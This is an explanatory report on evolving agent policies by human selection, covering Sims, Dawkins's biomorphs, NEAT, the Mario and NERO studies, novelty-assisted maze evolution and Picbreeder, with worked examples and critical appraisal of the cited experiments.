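# Evolving agent policies by human selection and preference

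## How evolution by human choice works

Interactive evolution is a method for developing designs, programs or behaviours through human choice. A computer produces a handful of candidates, a person picks the one or two that look best, and the computer makes slightly altered copies of those for the next round. Breeders of pigeons and roses work in much the same way. People have used the method on pictures, melodies, hearing aids, coffee blends and the behaviour of robots and other agents, the last of which is the subject of this report.

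An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a robot, a simulated car or a character in a game. Its policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions. The rule may also use memory of earlier steps, and it may pick actions at random from a distribution, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoPolicyGym*, a benchmark in which language-model agents rewrite policy code. A policy can be a large neural network or three lines of code. Either way, people can seldom tell how it will behave by reading it, so they run it and watch. A rollout is one recorded run, from when the environment resets to when it stops.

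The remaining terms come from evolutionary algorithms. The population is the set of candidates that exist at one time, and each round is a generation. Selection decides which candidates become parents. Variation makes new candidates from the parents, either by altering one of them (mutation) or by combining several (crossover). Most evolutionary algorithms select parents using a fitness function, a formula written in advance that gives every candidate a number, such as the metres a robot covers minus a penalty for each collision. In interactive evolution, a person replaces that formula.

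*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) borrows two more terms from biology. The genotype is the set of numbers or instructions that the computer copies and alters, and the phenotype is what appears when the computer carries them out. For a policy, the parameters are the genotype and the behaviour in a rollout is the phenotype. Mutation changes only the parameters, and the person judges the policy by its behaviour alone.

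### The loop, step by step

A session usually starts with a random population of policies generated by the computer. The computer runs each policy and records a rollout. All the policies should face the same situation, such as the same traffic or maze, because otherwise luck affects the person's choices.

Next the computer shows the rollouts. Woolley and Stanley (2012) describe the usual arrangement in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* as a panel of candidates, say three rows of four, from which the user picks the parents. The panel has to be small. Sims worked with 20 to 40 candidates at a time, while algorithms with an automatic fitness function commonly used 100 to 1,000 or more. Moving candidates are harder to judge than still ones. Takagi (2001) points out in the survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* that someone who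 watches clips one after another has to compare the current clip with a memory of the earlier ones.

Some systems then ask the person to rate candidates on five or seven levels, but the simplest ask only which one to keep. That choice must be converted into a number for the algorithm, and the conversion can be very crude. *EvoCraft* (2020) set fitness to 1.0 for the chosen candidate and 0.0 for all the others, and otherwise used an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

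The computer then varies the chosen candidates, and Sims gives an exact rule for doing this when each candidate is a list of parameters. The computer rescales every parameter to lie between 0 and 1 and copies the values from parent to child. With probability m, it adds a random amount between −d and +d to a value, and it moves any result outside the legal range back inside. He found m = 0.2 and d = 0.4 useful, far higher rates than in nature. If the person has picked two parents, the computer can take each parameter from one or the other at random, or pick a point on the straight line between them.

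The computer runs the new policies, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied or gets tired. According to Takagi, fatigue usually limits a session to 10 or 20 generations.

### A driving policy through three generations

Suppose a policy for motorway driving has two parameters. The first is the speed the car holds when the road ahead is clear, from 80 to 130 km/h. The second is the distance it keeps behind another vehicle, from 10 to 90 metres. The user wants calm driving but has never defined it in numbers. In each generation, she watches four one-minute rollouts on the same stretch of road with the same traffic, without seeing the parameters.

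With only two parameters, Sims's setting of m = 0.2 would leave 64% of the children identical to their parent (0.8 × 0.8), so in this example the computer alters both parameters every time. It also takes smaller steps (d = 0.3), of at most 15 km/h or 24 metres.

| Generation | A | B | C | D | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 km/h, 18 m | 96 km/h, 34 m | 112 km/h, 62 m | 84 km/h, 14 m | C |
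| 2 | 104 km/h, 78 m | 119 km/h, 70 m | 99 km/h, 47 m | 110 km/h, 41 m | A |
| 3 | 117 km/h, 88 m | 92 km/h, 74 m | 101 km/h, 60 m | 108 km/h, 66 m | B |

The first four policies are random draws from the whole range. She dismisses A, which tailgates, and D, which is slow but sits 14 metres behind a lorry. She hesitates between B and C, then chooses C. The program records only that she preferred C to the other three on this occasion. It doesn't record her hesitation, how she would rank the other three, or her reason. A preference for long gaps or for speeds around 110 km/h would explain her choice.

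To make the second generation, the computer rescales C to (0.64, 0.65) and adds random amounts. For the new candidate A, these are −0.16 and +0.20, which gives (0.48, 0.85), or 104 km/h and 78 metres. She picks A. A reader of the log could now rule out a simple preference for 110 km/h, because the new D drove at exactly that speed and lost, and a preference for the slowest candidate, because the new C was slower than A. A preference for the longest gap fits both of her choices.

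The program does none of this reasoning. In its plain form, it keeps the new parent and discards the rest. It cannot determine whether 104 km/h and 78 metres improves on the previous parent, because that parent was not among the four clips.

In the third generation she picks B, which rules out the longest-gap theory, since A left 88 metres and B only 74. All three choices do fit a rule based on the gap in seconds, which is distance divided by speed. Her picks ran about 2.0, 2.7 and 2.9 seconds behind the vehicle in front, each time the longest of the four. But "the slowest car among those that leave more than 60 metres" fits just as well. A car doing 80 km/h with a gap of 62 metres would rank above her latest choice under the second rule and below it under the first. Three choices are too few to show which rule she is following, and she may be following neither. She may be reacting to how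 hard the car brakes, which depends on both parameters and on the traffic.

Even so, the parent has moved from 112 km/h and 62 metres to 92 km/h and 74 metres, and the car drives more calmly than anything in the first generation, although nobody has defined "calm". If she stops here, she will have a policy she likes but no description of her preferences.

She may not need many more rounds. Takagi observes that the target of such a search is an area, not a point, because candidates a person cannot tell apart count as equally good, and she will hardly notice the difference between 92 and 93 km/h. The program could also make better use of her earlier choices. Sims suggested giving the search "momentum", so that if a user keeps picking candidates in one direction from the parent, the next mutations tend to continue that way.

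### Biomorphs, pictures and a definition

The first well-known program of this kind evolved drawings rather than agents. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote it for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show readers how small changes add up under cumulative selection. Nine numbers, which he called genes, controlled a routine that drew branching figures. *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* describes a parent in the middle of the screen surrounded by its offspring (fourteen, according to a correction in the published text), each with a little added to or subtracted from its genes. The user clicked on one, which moved to the centre and produced the next set of offspring. Repeating this process produced shapes that looked like insects and flowers, known as biomorphs. According to *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006), later artists adopted the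 program's division of labour, in which the computer blindly generates all the variants and the person only selects among them.

Dawkins later raised the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding some for symmetry and for bodies made of repeated segments, and selection then produced creatures that it could not have produced before. Policies are limited by their parameters in the same way. The driver in the example has no parameter for changing lanes, so no amount of selection will produce one that changes lanes.

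Sims addressed this limit. He first evolved three-dimensional plants from a fixed list of 21 parameters, typically in 5 to 20 generations. For images, he replaced the list with a formula that computes the colour of every pixel, and mutation could rewrite the formula. A mutation could replace one function with another, such as an absolute value with a cosine, or wrap a term inside a new operation, so the formulas and the space of possible pictures grew. Interesting images often took 10 to 40 generations. Users did not need to understand the formulas, and Sims reports that most soon stopped trying to.

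A decade later, Takagi gathered about 250 papers and gave the field its standard definition, evolutionary computation in which a human user replaces the fitness function. He called this the narrow definition. The broad one covers any evolutionary system with an interactive interface, such as a nurse-scheduling program in which the head nurse adds constraints after seeing a bad roster. From here on, *interactive evolution* has the narrow meaning. The method belongs to a larger family that *LAPPI* (2025), a paper on optimisation with help from language models, calls interactive optimisation. These procedures are for cases where users cannot specify their preferences in advance, so the system revises the problem after each round of their feedback.

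### Three ways to use a person's judgement

Somebody who wants a calm driver can express that preference as a formula before the search begins, for example by subtracting a point for every hard brake and adding one for every kilometre. The computer can then score any number of candidates without anyone watching them. Wang and colleagues use this kind of scoring throughout. In their car-racing task, each coding agent had 128 training episodes in which to improve a policy, and the environment supplied the rewards. The two best policies averaged 604.1 and 602.3 on fresh runs, a difference that a spectator might well miss.

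She can also compare examples and let a program work out the formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict their answers. A policy then learned by trial and error to score well on the network's predictions. This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Learning by trial and error takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate, but with the reward model people had to judge less than 1% of it. About 1,300 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves, were enough to teach an agent in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars for much of the time.

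Or she can select all the parents herself, as in the example, with no formula to score the candidates. The search then stops whenever she does, but she is free to change her mind. Woolley and Stanley expect her to, arguing that a person's criteria will probably shift over the course of evolution as she sees what is possible. Takagi makes the same distinction between the last two approaches. One builds a model of human evaluation and optimises against it, while the other puts the human into the system as a black box.

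Reward modelling and evolution by human choice can use the same data. Her three clicks give nine comparisons, each winner against three losers, and somebody could fit a reward model to them afterwards. The two methods differ in whether they use her answers to fit a lasting function or just to choose a parent immediately.

### Recognising what one cannot specify

Human selection is slow and tires the person doing it. The argument for using it is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot write down. Calm driving, for example, is hard to score. If the score only penalises acceleration, a car that stays parked does perfectly. If it also rewards distance covered, the search may produce a car that holds 130 km/h and brakes late, depending on the weights.

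Specialists also struggle to design good reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws almost everywhere. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from those manual checks. It judged one of them, whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

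Research on lighting design offers some evidence that choosing can work better, which experts' faulty formulas alone do not prove. In experiments that Takagi summarises, people adjusted three lights on a computer-generated figure to create a particular impression, either by hand or by interactive evolution. Evolution helped people with little or no experience, who could tell good lighting from bad but lacked the skill to produce it. Experienced designers did not benefit significantly, since they knew what they wanted and how to get it. If the same pattern holds for policies, the method should help a passenger who can recognise a calm ride more than an engineer who can already specify the braking curve she wants.

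## Breeding neural-network controllers by watching them act

The motorway policy had only two parameters, and anyone could say what each did. A neural network is harder to interpret. Sensor readings enter at its input nodes, each connection between nodes multiplies the value it carries by a number called its weight, and the values that reach the output nodes determine the action. Even a small controller has dozens of weights, and none of them means much alone. Changing one may have no visible effect, or it may make the agent move in circles. So people judge a network by what the agent does, as they did with the motorway policy.

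Evolving neural networks is called neuroevolution. The simplest version keeps the network's layout fixed and treats its weights as a list, so Sims's rule of copying the list and slightly changing some of its values still works. But somebody has to choose the layout in advance. With too few nodes, the network can't produce the behaviour, and with too many, the search has to cover far more combinations of weights than the task needs. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves the layout along with the weights.

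### How NEAT alters a network

NEAT's genotype is a list with one entry, or gene, for each connection. Each gene includes a switch that turns the connection on or off and a serial number that records when the connection first appeared, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms for Controllers in Games*, a student seminar paper (Mautschke, 2019).

In NEAT, mutation can change a weight, connect two unconnected nodes, or add a node by splitting an existing connection. To split a connection, NEAT disables its gene and creates two new ones, one for a connection into the new node with a weight of 1, and one for a connection out of it with the old weight. The child therefore behaves much like its parent at first.

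Crossover is harder because two parents may have different layouts, so the fifth gene in one list may be unrelated to the fifth gene in the other. The serial numbers solve this because they pass from parent to child unchanged, as Stanley, Bryant and colleagues (2006) explain in *Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game*. Suppose one parent has genes 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the other has 1, 2 and 4. Genes 1 and 2 match, so the child can take each from either parent. NEAT copies unmatched genes from the fitter parent, so if that is the first one, the child also gets 3 and 5. When a person has picked both parents without ranking them, the program can draw the unmatched genes from both at random.

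New structure often makes a network perform worse at first, because evolution has not yet adjusted the weights around it. NEAT therefore sorts networks into species by how much their genes differ, and each network competes mainly within its own species. This gives a network with a new node some time to improve before it has to beat the rest of the population.

NEAT also starts with small networks that have no hidden nodes, meaning none between the inputs and the outputs. Mutation gradually adds structure, and selection removes whatever doesn't help. The search therefore starts with few weights and adds more only as they prove useful. Stanley and colleagues argue that this can lead to solutions that would be impractical to find by searching a large network's weights from the start.

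### Breeding Super Mario

In NEAT, a person can choose which networks reproduce as well as a formula can. Sørensen, Olsen and Risi (2016), in *Breeding a Diversity of Super Mario Behaviors*, let casual users do the selecting in a version of the platform game Super Mario Bros. The users didn't need to know how to program or how the game's characters work.

In the set-up Mautschke describes, each network received 15 inputs: a 3 × 3 grid of values for the squares around Mario, the angle and distance to each of the two nearest enemies, and two signals for whether he was on the ground and whether he could jump. The six outputs corresponded to the buttons for up, down, left, right, jump and fire, and an output above 0.5 pressed its button. If left and right both passed the threshold, the stronger one counted. A network that links each input directly to each output has 90 weights, so a user could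 learn little by inspecting them.

After each generation, the user watched nine short animations, each showing one controller playing. The user chose a favourite, and the algorithm used that choice to select parents. Some users had a specific goal, such as a Mario who kills every enemy or one who collects every coin.

The participants produced very diverse behaviours, and their controllers travelled as far as those evolved with a conventional fitness function. (Mautschke credits the human-guided controllers with a slight lead, but Sørensen and colleagues claim only that they did as well.) Although users were free to select for things other than distance, choosing by taste apparently did not reduce the controllers' basic competence.

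Sørensen and colleagues also conclude that automated approaches would have had difficulty producing such variety, but that is less clear. A program can count coins and dead enemies as easily as it can measure distance, so a programmer could write a fitness function for either of the goals above. Selection by eye is easier to justify for users who cannot write the function, or who want a Mario that looks timid or reckless, qualities the game does not measure. Variety also does not prove that users can control the result, since ten people could breed ten very different Marios without any of them getting the one they wanted.

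The inputs make some goals even harder to reach. A coin well outside the 3 × 3 grid does not affect any of the 15 inputs, so selection cannot produce a controller that detects it and moves towards it. At best, selection can favour habits that happen to collect coins, such as frequent jumping. A user who keeps choosing the Mario with the most coins would see the number of coins rise and then level off, with no indication of why.

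### Setting the sliders in NERO

A person can also steer evolution without choosing any parents. In NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), a 2005 video game, the player trains a team of simulated robots and then sends it into battle against a team trained by another player. NEAT controls the robots' evolution. The player places walls, flags and enemies on the training ground and adjusts sliders for behaviors such as approaching the enemy, hitting a target, avoiding fire and staying close to teammates. Each slider can be positive or negative. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, describes the sliders as coefficients in the fitness function.

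The fitness of a robot is then roughly

F = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … ,

where each b is a measurement of what the robot did and each w is the position of a slider. Take a robot P that scores 0.9 for approaching the enemy and 0.2 for avoiding fire, and a more careful robot Q that scores 0.4 and 0.8. With the sliders at 1 and 0.5, P has a fitness of 1.0 and Q of 0.8. If the player moves the second slider up to 1.5, P rises to 1.2 but Q rises to 1.6, and Q becomes the better parent. One movement of the hand has re-ranked every robot on the field, including those the player never looked at. By comparison, a click on a favourite Mario affects only the nine on the screen.

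Evolution has to run without visible breaks for this to work as a game. Ordinary NEAT replaces the whole population at once, which would make every robot's behaviour change at the same time. The real-time version, rtNEAT, replaces one of the worst robots every few ticks of the game clock with a child of two of the best. Players hardly notice each replacement, but they can see the team's behaviour change over time.

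*Interactive Neuroevolution* gives the example of a player who abruptly changes the goal from approaching the enemy to avoiding it. Most of the team has evolved to approach, but a few poorly performing robots stand still, wander about or run away. These robots now have the highest fitness, so their offspring take over, and within a few reproductions the team retreats.

Watching still matters in NERO because it shows the player what to change. Stanley and colleagues describe a team that attacked so strongly that its opponents backed up against the boundary wall. The attackers had learned to go round an enemy and strike from behind, which the wall now made impossible. After further training against a gun turret with its back to a wall, the robots learned to hover nearby, fire when the turret turned away and back off when it turned towards them. They developed this tactic without anyone specifying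 it, but only after somebody had noticed the weakness and built an exercise around it.

NERO had been downloaded more than 50,000 times by 2006, and players needed no background in machine learning. A later tournament suggests that many different strategies could work. Students on an online AI course in 2011 submitted 156 teams to a round robin, and the best team won 137 times. Analysts sorted the teams' behaviour into ten main strategies and found none that was clearly superior; how well a team carried out its strategy mattered more. Some of the top teams formed cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so no single score for each team could predict all the results.

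Somebody has to decide what to measure before players can use sliders. A player can ask for more distance from the enemy because the game measures it, but has to guess which mixture of approach, fire and dispersal will make the robots look brave. Direct selection avoids that guess, but the person has to compare the candidates in every generation.

### Rules, demonstrations and easier tasks

*Human-Assisted Neuroevolution Through Shaping, Advice and Examples* (Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) tested several other kinds of help in OpenNERO, an open-source research version of the game. The 16 participants were first-year university students who had used neuroevolution before and had attended a lecture on it. Each student worked on three tasks, once with a handwritten script and once with one form of assisted evolution, though not always in that order. The underlying algorithm was always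 NEAT with a population of 50. As a control, the researchers ran NEAT without help 30 times on each task.

Students in the examples group drove an agent from start to finish with the keyboard. The program cut the recorded path into ten-step segments and trained each network to follow them. The network's children inherited the changes to its weights.

Advice took the form of short rules, such as "if there is a wall on this side, move forward and turn the other way". The program converted the rules into small pieces of network and spliced them into the population, where evolution could improve, reuse or discard them. *Interactive Neuroevolution* summarises an earlier experiment in which evolution revised such advice. Robots had to reach a flag on the far side of a wall, and some were advised to go round to the right. These robots learned faster than those without advice. When the experimenters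 moved the flag so that the left side was better, the advised robots adapted very quickly, because evolution had to change only the direction of the turn. After they moved the flag again, advice made no difference.

With shaping, students changed the task instead of the agent. They could remove walls, slow down a moving target, or begin with one target and add the others later.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Best method | Attempts with that method |
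|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Get round a wall to a target | Examples | 5 |
| Target chasing | Catch a target moving in a circle | Advice | 3 |
| Resource gathering | Collect four targets behind two walls | Shaping | 6 |

NEAT alone beat handwritten scripts on all three tasks, and on each task one form of assistance beat NEAT alone. In obstacle avoidance, everyone who used examples succeeded before the unassisted runs did, while advice and shaping did worse than NEAT alone. In target chasing, nobody succeeded with shaping or a script.

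Karpov and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nature of each task. A path round a wall is easy to demonstrate. An interception course is easier to state as a rule, whereas practising on a slow target teaches a very different movement from the one needed to catch a fast target. Collecting four things divides naturally into collecting one, then two, and so on.

The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Advice's win in the chasing task is based on three attempts at most, and students tried advice only nine times across all tasks. The researchers shrank the sample further by leaving out each student's first combination of task and method, because people improved once they were used to the interface. They report no significance tests, and a different group of three students might well have produced a different winner.

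Their measure of speed also depends on how often users failed, because it divides the total time that all users of a method spent by the number of solutions they found. If four students work for 30 minutes each and one succeeds, the result is 120 minutes per solution, although nobody was allowed to work on a combination for more than 30. On the other hand, measuring clock time favored unassisted NEAT, which ran at full speed in the background throughout, while students paused to think, write rules or watch. The assisted methods needed fewer trials in the simulator, which would matter more with physical robots, where each trial is slow and may break something.

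In every task, this experiment selected parents by score rather than by human preference. Agents earned one point for each target they reached and a fraction of a point for getting close. The study therefore compares ways of helping a search with a predefined goal, and doesn't show how well direct human selection would have worked. I would guess that it would have done poorly at target chasing, since early candidates all miss and a viewer has to decide which miss looks most promising.

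### The cost of watching

Direct selection also has to work with very few candidates. A user who chooses from nine animations for 20 generations sees 180 controllers. In one automated Mario experiment that Mautschke describes, by contrast, NEAT evolved 100 controllers at a time for 1,000 generations, or 100,000 in total, and tried each one on 25 levels.

A panel of nine also weakens NEAT, because three species would have only three members each. Speciation cannot protect a new network from the user's choices. If an extra node makes Mario walk into a pit, she will probably choose another clip, and the node will be lost even if a few more generations would have made it useful. When all nine candidates descend from one favourite, there are also fewer stragglers like those that let a NERO team change direction so quickly.

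Showing more candidates would help the search but take more of the user's time. If she watches N clips of t seconds one after another, then thinks for d seconds, a session of G generations lasts G × (Nt + d) seconds. With nine clips of 20 seconds and 10 seconds of thought, 20 generations take 63 minutes. Playing all nine clips side by side could cut that to 10 minutes, but she can't follow nine Mario runs at once, so she must let the clips repeat or miss some of what happens. Shorter clips also save time, but they hide whatever the controller does later in the run.

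Karpov's students faced a similar trade-off, although they were only monitoring the search. They could watch every action in a visible mode or run evolution four to five times faster in the background.

Fatigue, which researchers use to mean boredom as much as tiredness, also limits these sessions. Lehman and Miikkulainen's *Boosting Interactive Evolution Using Human Computation* mentions both as reasons why a single user can make only so many evaluations. Takagi's figure of 10 to 20 generations comes from his survey of the field and is best read as a summary of how long sessions usually last, not as a fixed limit on human patience. Sims's users, who judged still images, could go on for twice as long. The number and length of the clips would be a better guide for planning a session than the number of generations.

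When people stop is also a poor measure of how good their last choices were. An experimenter could measure the quality of those choices by showing the same panel twice, a minute apart, both early and late in the session. If users agreed with themselves less often towards the end, fatigue would be a likely cause. Showing a panel from the start of the session again near the end would be less informative, because the user might have changed her mind about what she wanted. The experimenter would also have to allow for practice, since a user's earliest choices may be unreliable while the interface is new to her. Karpov's students, for example, got better after their first attempt.

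Designers have tried to get more out of each session by letting users do more than select. Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020) built a tool for designing Mario and Zelda levels and ran a small user study in which people either used evolution alone or directly edited the numbers from which the program generates a level. Editing suits levels because users see the result of a change at once. It would be much less practical for a controller's weights, since the user would have to rerun the controller after each change and work out what was different.

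Enjoyment may also matter, since people may put up with a longer session if they like what they are doing. But how much people like a method is a bad guide to whether it works. When Karpov and colleagues asked their students to rate the methods, examples came first, apparently because driving an agent was the most fun, and scripting came second despite its poor results.

*Interactive Neuroevolution* describes a proposal for the program to choose when to request human help. It would look for situations that the population had rarely met, or in which its members chose the most different actions, and prompt the user for a rule or a demonstration. If evolution stalled, it would suggest changing the rewards or the training environment, for example by making the task harder or undoing earlier simplifications. Lehman and Miikkulainen point to websites where users build on one another's work, which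 spreads the effort over many people. Another way to reduce each user's effort is to have the computer search for unfamiliar behaviour between her choices, so that she chooses less often.

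## Choosing promising candidates without a stated goal

Having a computer search for unfamiliar behaviour between a person's choices saves her time and avoids a weakness of fitness functions. A function that rewards closeness to a goal gives a lower score to every candidate that moves away from it, even when the only way to reach the goal is to move away first.

### Dead ends close to the goal

Woolley and Stanley studied the problem with a simulated robot in two mazes, one medium and one hard, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had designed for earlier experiments. The robot has no map, only six rangefinders that measure the distance to the walls and four sensors that give the rough direction of the goal. A network evolved by NEAT turns the sensor readings into a speed and a rate of turn. Each robot gets 400 time steps, enough only for a fairly direct route, and succeeds if it finishes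 within five units of the goal.

The obvious fitness function measures how close to the goal the robot finishes, but both mazes contain dead ends that are near the goal and walled off from it. Suppose robot A stops in one of these, 10 units from the goal, while robot B stops 60 units away, in the corridor that leads round the wall. A scores higher and becomes the parent. To get any further, A's descendants would have to leave the dead end, which would lower their scores, so selection removes those that do.

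Researchers call this deception, because the fitness function favours candidates that lead away from the solution. Robot B is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which evolution can reach a good one, whether or not the two look alike. Deception can make a search fail most of the time. On the hard maze, evolution that selected robots for ending close to the goal succeeded in only 4 of 30 runs, although each run could try up to 250,000 robots.

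A programmer who knew the stepping stones to a solution could write a function that rewarded them. In a maze, this would mean specifying the route. But for most tasks worth automating, nobody knows the stepping stones in advance.

### Rewarding unfamiliar behaviour

Novelty search leaves the goal out of selection altogether. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour that the search has already produced. The score, called sparseness, is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

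ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it finishes, and Woolley and Stanley set k to 15.

If k = 3 and many robots have already finished in the dead end, A's nearest neighbours might be 2, 3 and 4 units away, for a sparseness of 3. Few robots have reached B's corridor, so B's nearest neighbours might be 20, 25 and 30 units away, for a sparseness of 25. B now becomes the parent. The program also keeps an archive of earlier behaviours that were new enough when they appeared, which makes the search less likely to return to them.

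Many different networks produce the same behaviour, such as driving into the nearest wall, so novelty search has far fewer behaviours to explore than there are networks. Because NEAT starts with small networks, the search works through the simple behaviours before moving on to complicated ones. In the hard maze, novelty search reached the goal after 33,320 robots on average, without rewarding any robot for getting closer to it.

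Novelty search still depends on someone deciding which behaviours count as different. If behaviours are compared only by where the robot stops, gliding round a corner and scraping along the wall count as the same when they end at the same spot. A large space may also contain endless behaviours that are new but useless, and Woolley and Stanley cite earlier work in which novelty search got lost in such spaces. They put a person back into the loop because people can often see at once that a new behaviour won't lead to anything useful.

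### Step, Novelty and Optimize

Their method, novelty-assisted interactive evolution, shows the user 12 robots at a time. Each appears as a trail on the map of the maze, so she can see a whole run at a glance instead of watching a video. She selects the robots she finds promising and then presses one of three buttons.

*Step* is ordinary interactive evolution. *Novelty* makes 250 variations of the user's selection and runs novelty search on them in the background until it finds at least 12 robots that differ enough from everything the session has produced. The user then sees these robots, the most novel first. If they take too long to appear, the program lowers the novelty threshold. *Optimize* starts a conventional search from the user's selection, using distance to the goal. Woolley and Stanley intended it for the last stretch, when no wall is in the way and distance is no longer misleading.

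Six users, none of them an author of the study, each evolved five successful robots for each maze, which gave 30 runs per maze. Users could start again if they thought they were stuck, but the robots from the abandoned attempt still counted towards the total. The automated methods also had 30 runs on each maze.

| Method | Robots tried on the medium maze (average) | Robots tried on the hard maze (average) |
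|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |
| Points along the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Novelty search | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Novelty search with a person choosing | 6,729 | 7,481 |

On the hard maze, users made about 32 choices per run, one for every 230 or so robots. If a user looked at a single panel of 12 before each choice, she saw about 5% of the robots and the computer dealt with the rest. She pressed *Novelty* 59% of the time, *Step* 29% and *Optimize* 12%. A run took 402 seconds on average, including her thinking time, which was 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone. (Woolley and Stanley's introduction claims a gain of eight to ten times in clock time, but among their detailed results only the comparison with distance-based evolution on the medium maze, at 9.1 times, is that large.)

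The resulting networks were also simpler. On the hard maze, they averaged 0.5 hidden nodes, compared with 3.3 for novelty search. A plot of the robots' final positions shows how people steered the search. Few robots ended up in the dead ends, and many clustered at junctions, where users were apparently trying to get one to turn the corner.

On the medium maze, users made 30 choices on average with a standard deviation of 40, so a few runs must have been very long. The significance tests treat the 30 runs as independent, although they came from only six people, who may have improved with practice. The gap is more than three to one, so it is probably real despite both problems, but its size for a new group of users is much less certain.

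The users knew the goal was for the robot to reach the end of the maze. The screen highlighted any robot that got there, and *Optimize* measured the distance for them. But they never had to write down which intermediate behaviours deserved a reward.

### Users who could see the map

An obvious objection is that the users had the map in front of them and the algorithms did not. Woolley and Stanley anticipated this and ran a search whose fitness function knew the way. They placed waypoints along the correct route and scored each robot by

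f = n + (1 − d),

where n is the number of waypoints it has reached and d is the share of the distance to the next one that remains. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered a quarter of the way to the fourth scores 3 + (1 − 0.75), or 3.25. A dead end no longer earns anything extra. This search still needed 26,954 robots on the hard maze, 3.6 times as many as the users did.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a robot's route through the maze differs from evolution's route through the possible networks. A robot may get further than the others because of a habit that prevents its descendants from going any further. A robot that doubles back before rejoining the correct path may be as poor a parent as one stuck in a dead end. People notice loops and jerky trails, and they would take longer to put such hints into a formula than to act on them.

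The argument is sensible, but the control does not fully support it. It tests one way of using the route, as a score in an otherwise conventional search. The users had the route, but also novelty search, optimisation and the option of starting again. Perhaps that combination works well whoever does the choosing. A closer comparison would be a program that picked from each panel the robot furthest along the waypoints and then pressed *Novelty*. It would also help to hide the walls from some users, so that they had to judge by the trails alone, and to give others only the *Step* button. The experiment included none of these conditions, so it can't separate the effect of the users' judgement about robots from the effect of the tools and the map.

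All six users were also familiar with novelty search and evolutionary algorithms, so they probably had some sense of when a search was stuck and when it was safe to switch to *Optimize*. Woolley and Stanley chose such people deliberately, because they see the method as a substitute for the hours researchers spend on fitness functions. Their figures are therefore estimates for practitioners, and someone without this background might need many more choices.

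Woolley and Stanley think people would judge stepping stones as well in other tasks, such as evolving a two-legged robot to walk. If the robot's legs swing rhythmically before it falls over, an observer can see that the swing is a start, while a function that measures distance walked gives it almost no credit. They did not test this. In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) later applied the method to a simulated octopus arm and reports that human guidance sped up the evolution of its controllers. Here too, a viewer can follow the whole movement and see what is in the way.

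### Picbreeder and the Skull

Woolley and Stanley drew on Picbreeder, a website where the public bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016, for the idea that people are good at spotting stepping stones. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The user saw 15 images and selected one or more as parents, and NEAT produced the next 15 from them.

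Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could start from those results, which the site called branching. A lineage could therefore continue after any one person lost patience. The Skull image took 74 generations in total, the Butterfly 90 and a car 106. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) counts 9,758 published images and traces one car's ancestry back through a frog, which someone looking for cars would have had no reason to keep, and then through an eye and a face.

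Woolley and Stanley then ran an automated search for some of these pictures, using the algorithm that had originally evolved them but with a fitness function that rewarded similarity to the finished image. The search never reproduced the Skull in 20 runs of 30,000 generations each. It could recover simpler targets, but according to Woolley the new networks were up to three times as complex as the originals and assembled the image piece by piece.

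The 74 generations people needed and the 600,000 in which the search failed are not directly comparable, because the search had to produce one particular skull, whereas no user had to produce a skull at all. If the lineage had led to a different recognizable image, such as a teapot, someone would have published that instead. People asked to breed that exact Skull from a random start might also fail, especially if they kept choosing whatever looked most like a skull.

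The experiment demonstrates deception, meaning that resemblance to the finished picture is a poor guide to which ancestors lead to it. But the result holds only for that kind of search. Earle and colleagues note that later researchers got closer to Picbreeder images by rewarding variety as well as resemblance, and that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, reproduces the images well when the network's layout is fixed beforehand.

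Picbreeder gives some reason to think that two practices could help in evolving agents: keeping an odd candidate because it is interesting, and letting people build on one another's results. But a person judging a picture can see all of it, while a rollout shows only how a policy behaved in the situations it happened to meet. Picbreeder's users also didn't need their pictures to do anything, so they could be pleased with whatever turned up, whereas someone who needs a policy that drives calmly can't accept an impressive parking manoeuvre instead. The maze experiment is better evidence about controllers, though it is much smaller and its users knew what they were looking for.

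### Inside the networks that people bred

Two networks can draw the same picture and still work very differently. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared three Picbreeder networks, for the Skull, the Butterfly and an apple, with networks trained to draw the same pictures. They first converted each Picbreeder network into a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same computation. Then they took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. The trained networks' pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

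Because the input is a grid of pixels, each neuron's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the original Skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later neurons build on it. In the trained copy, only the final output is symmetric, and the layers before it show irregular patterns.

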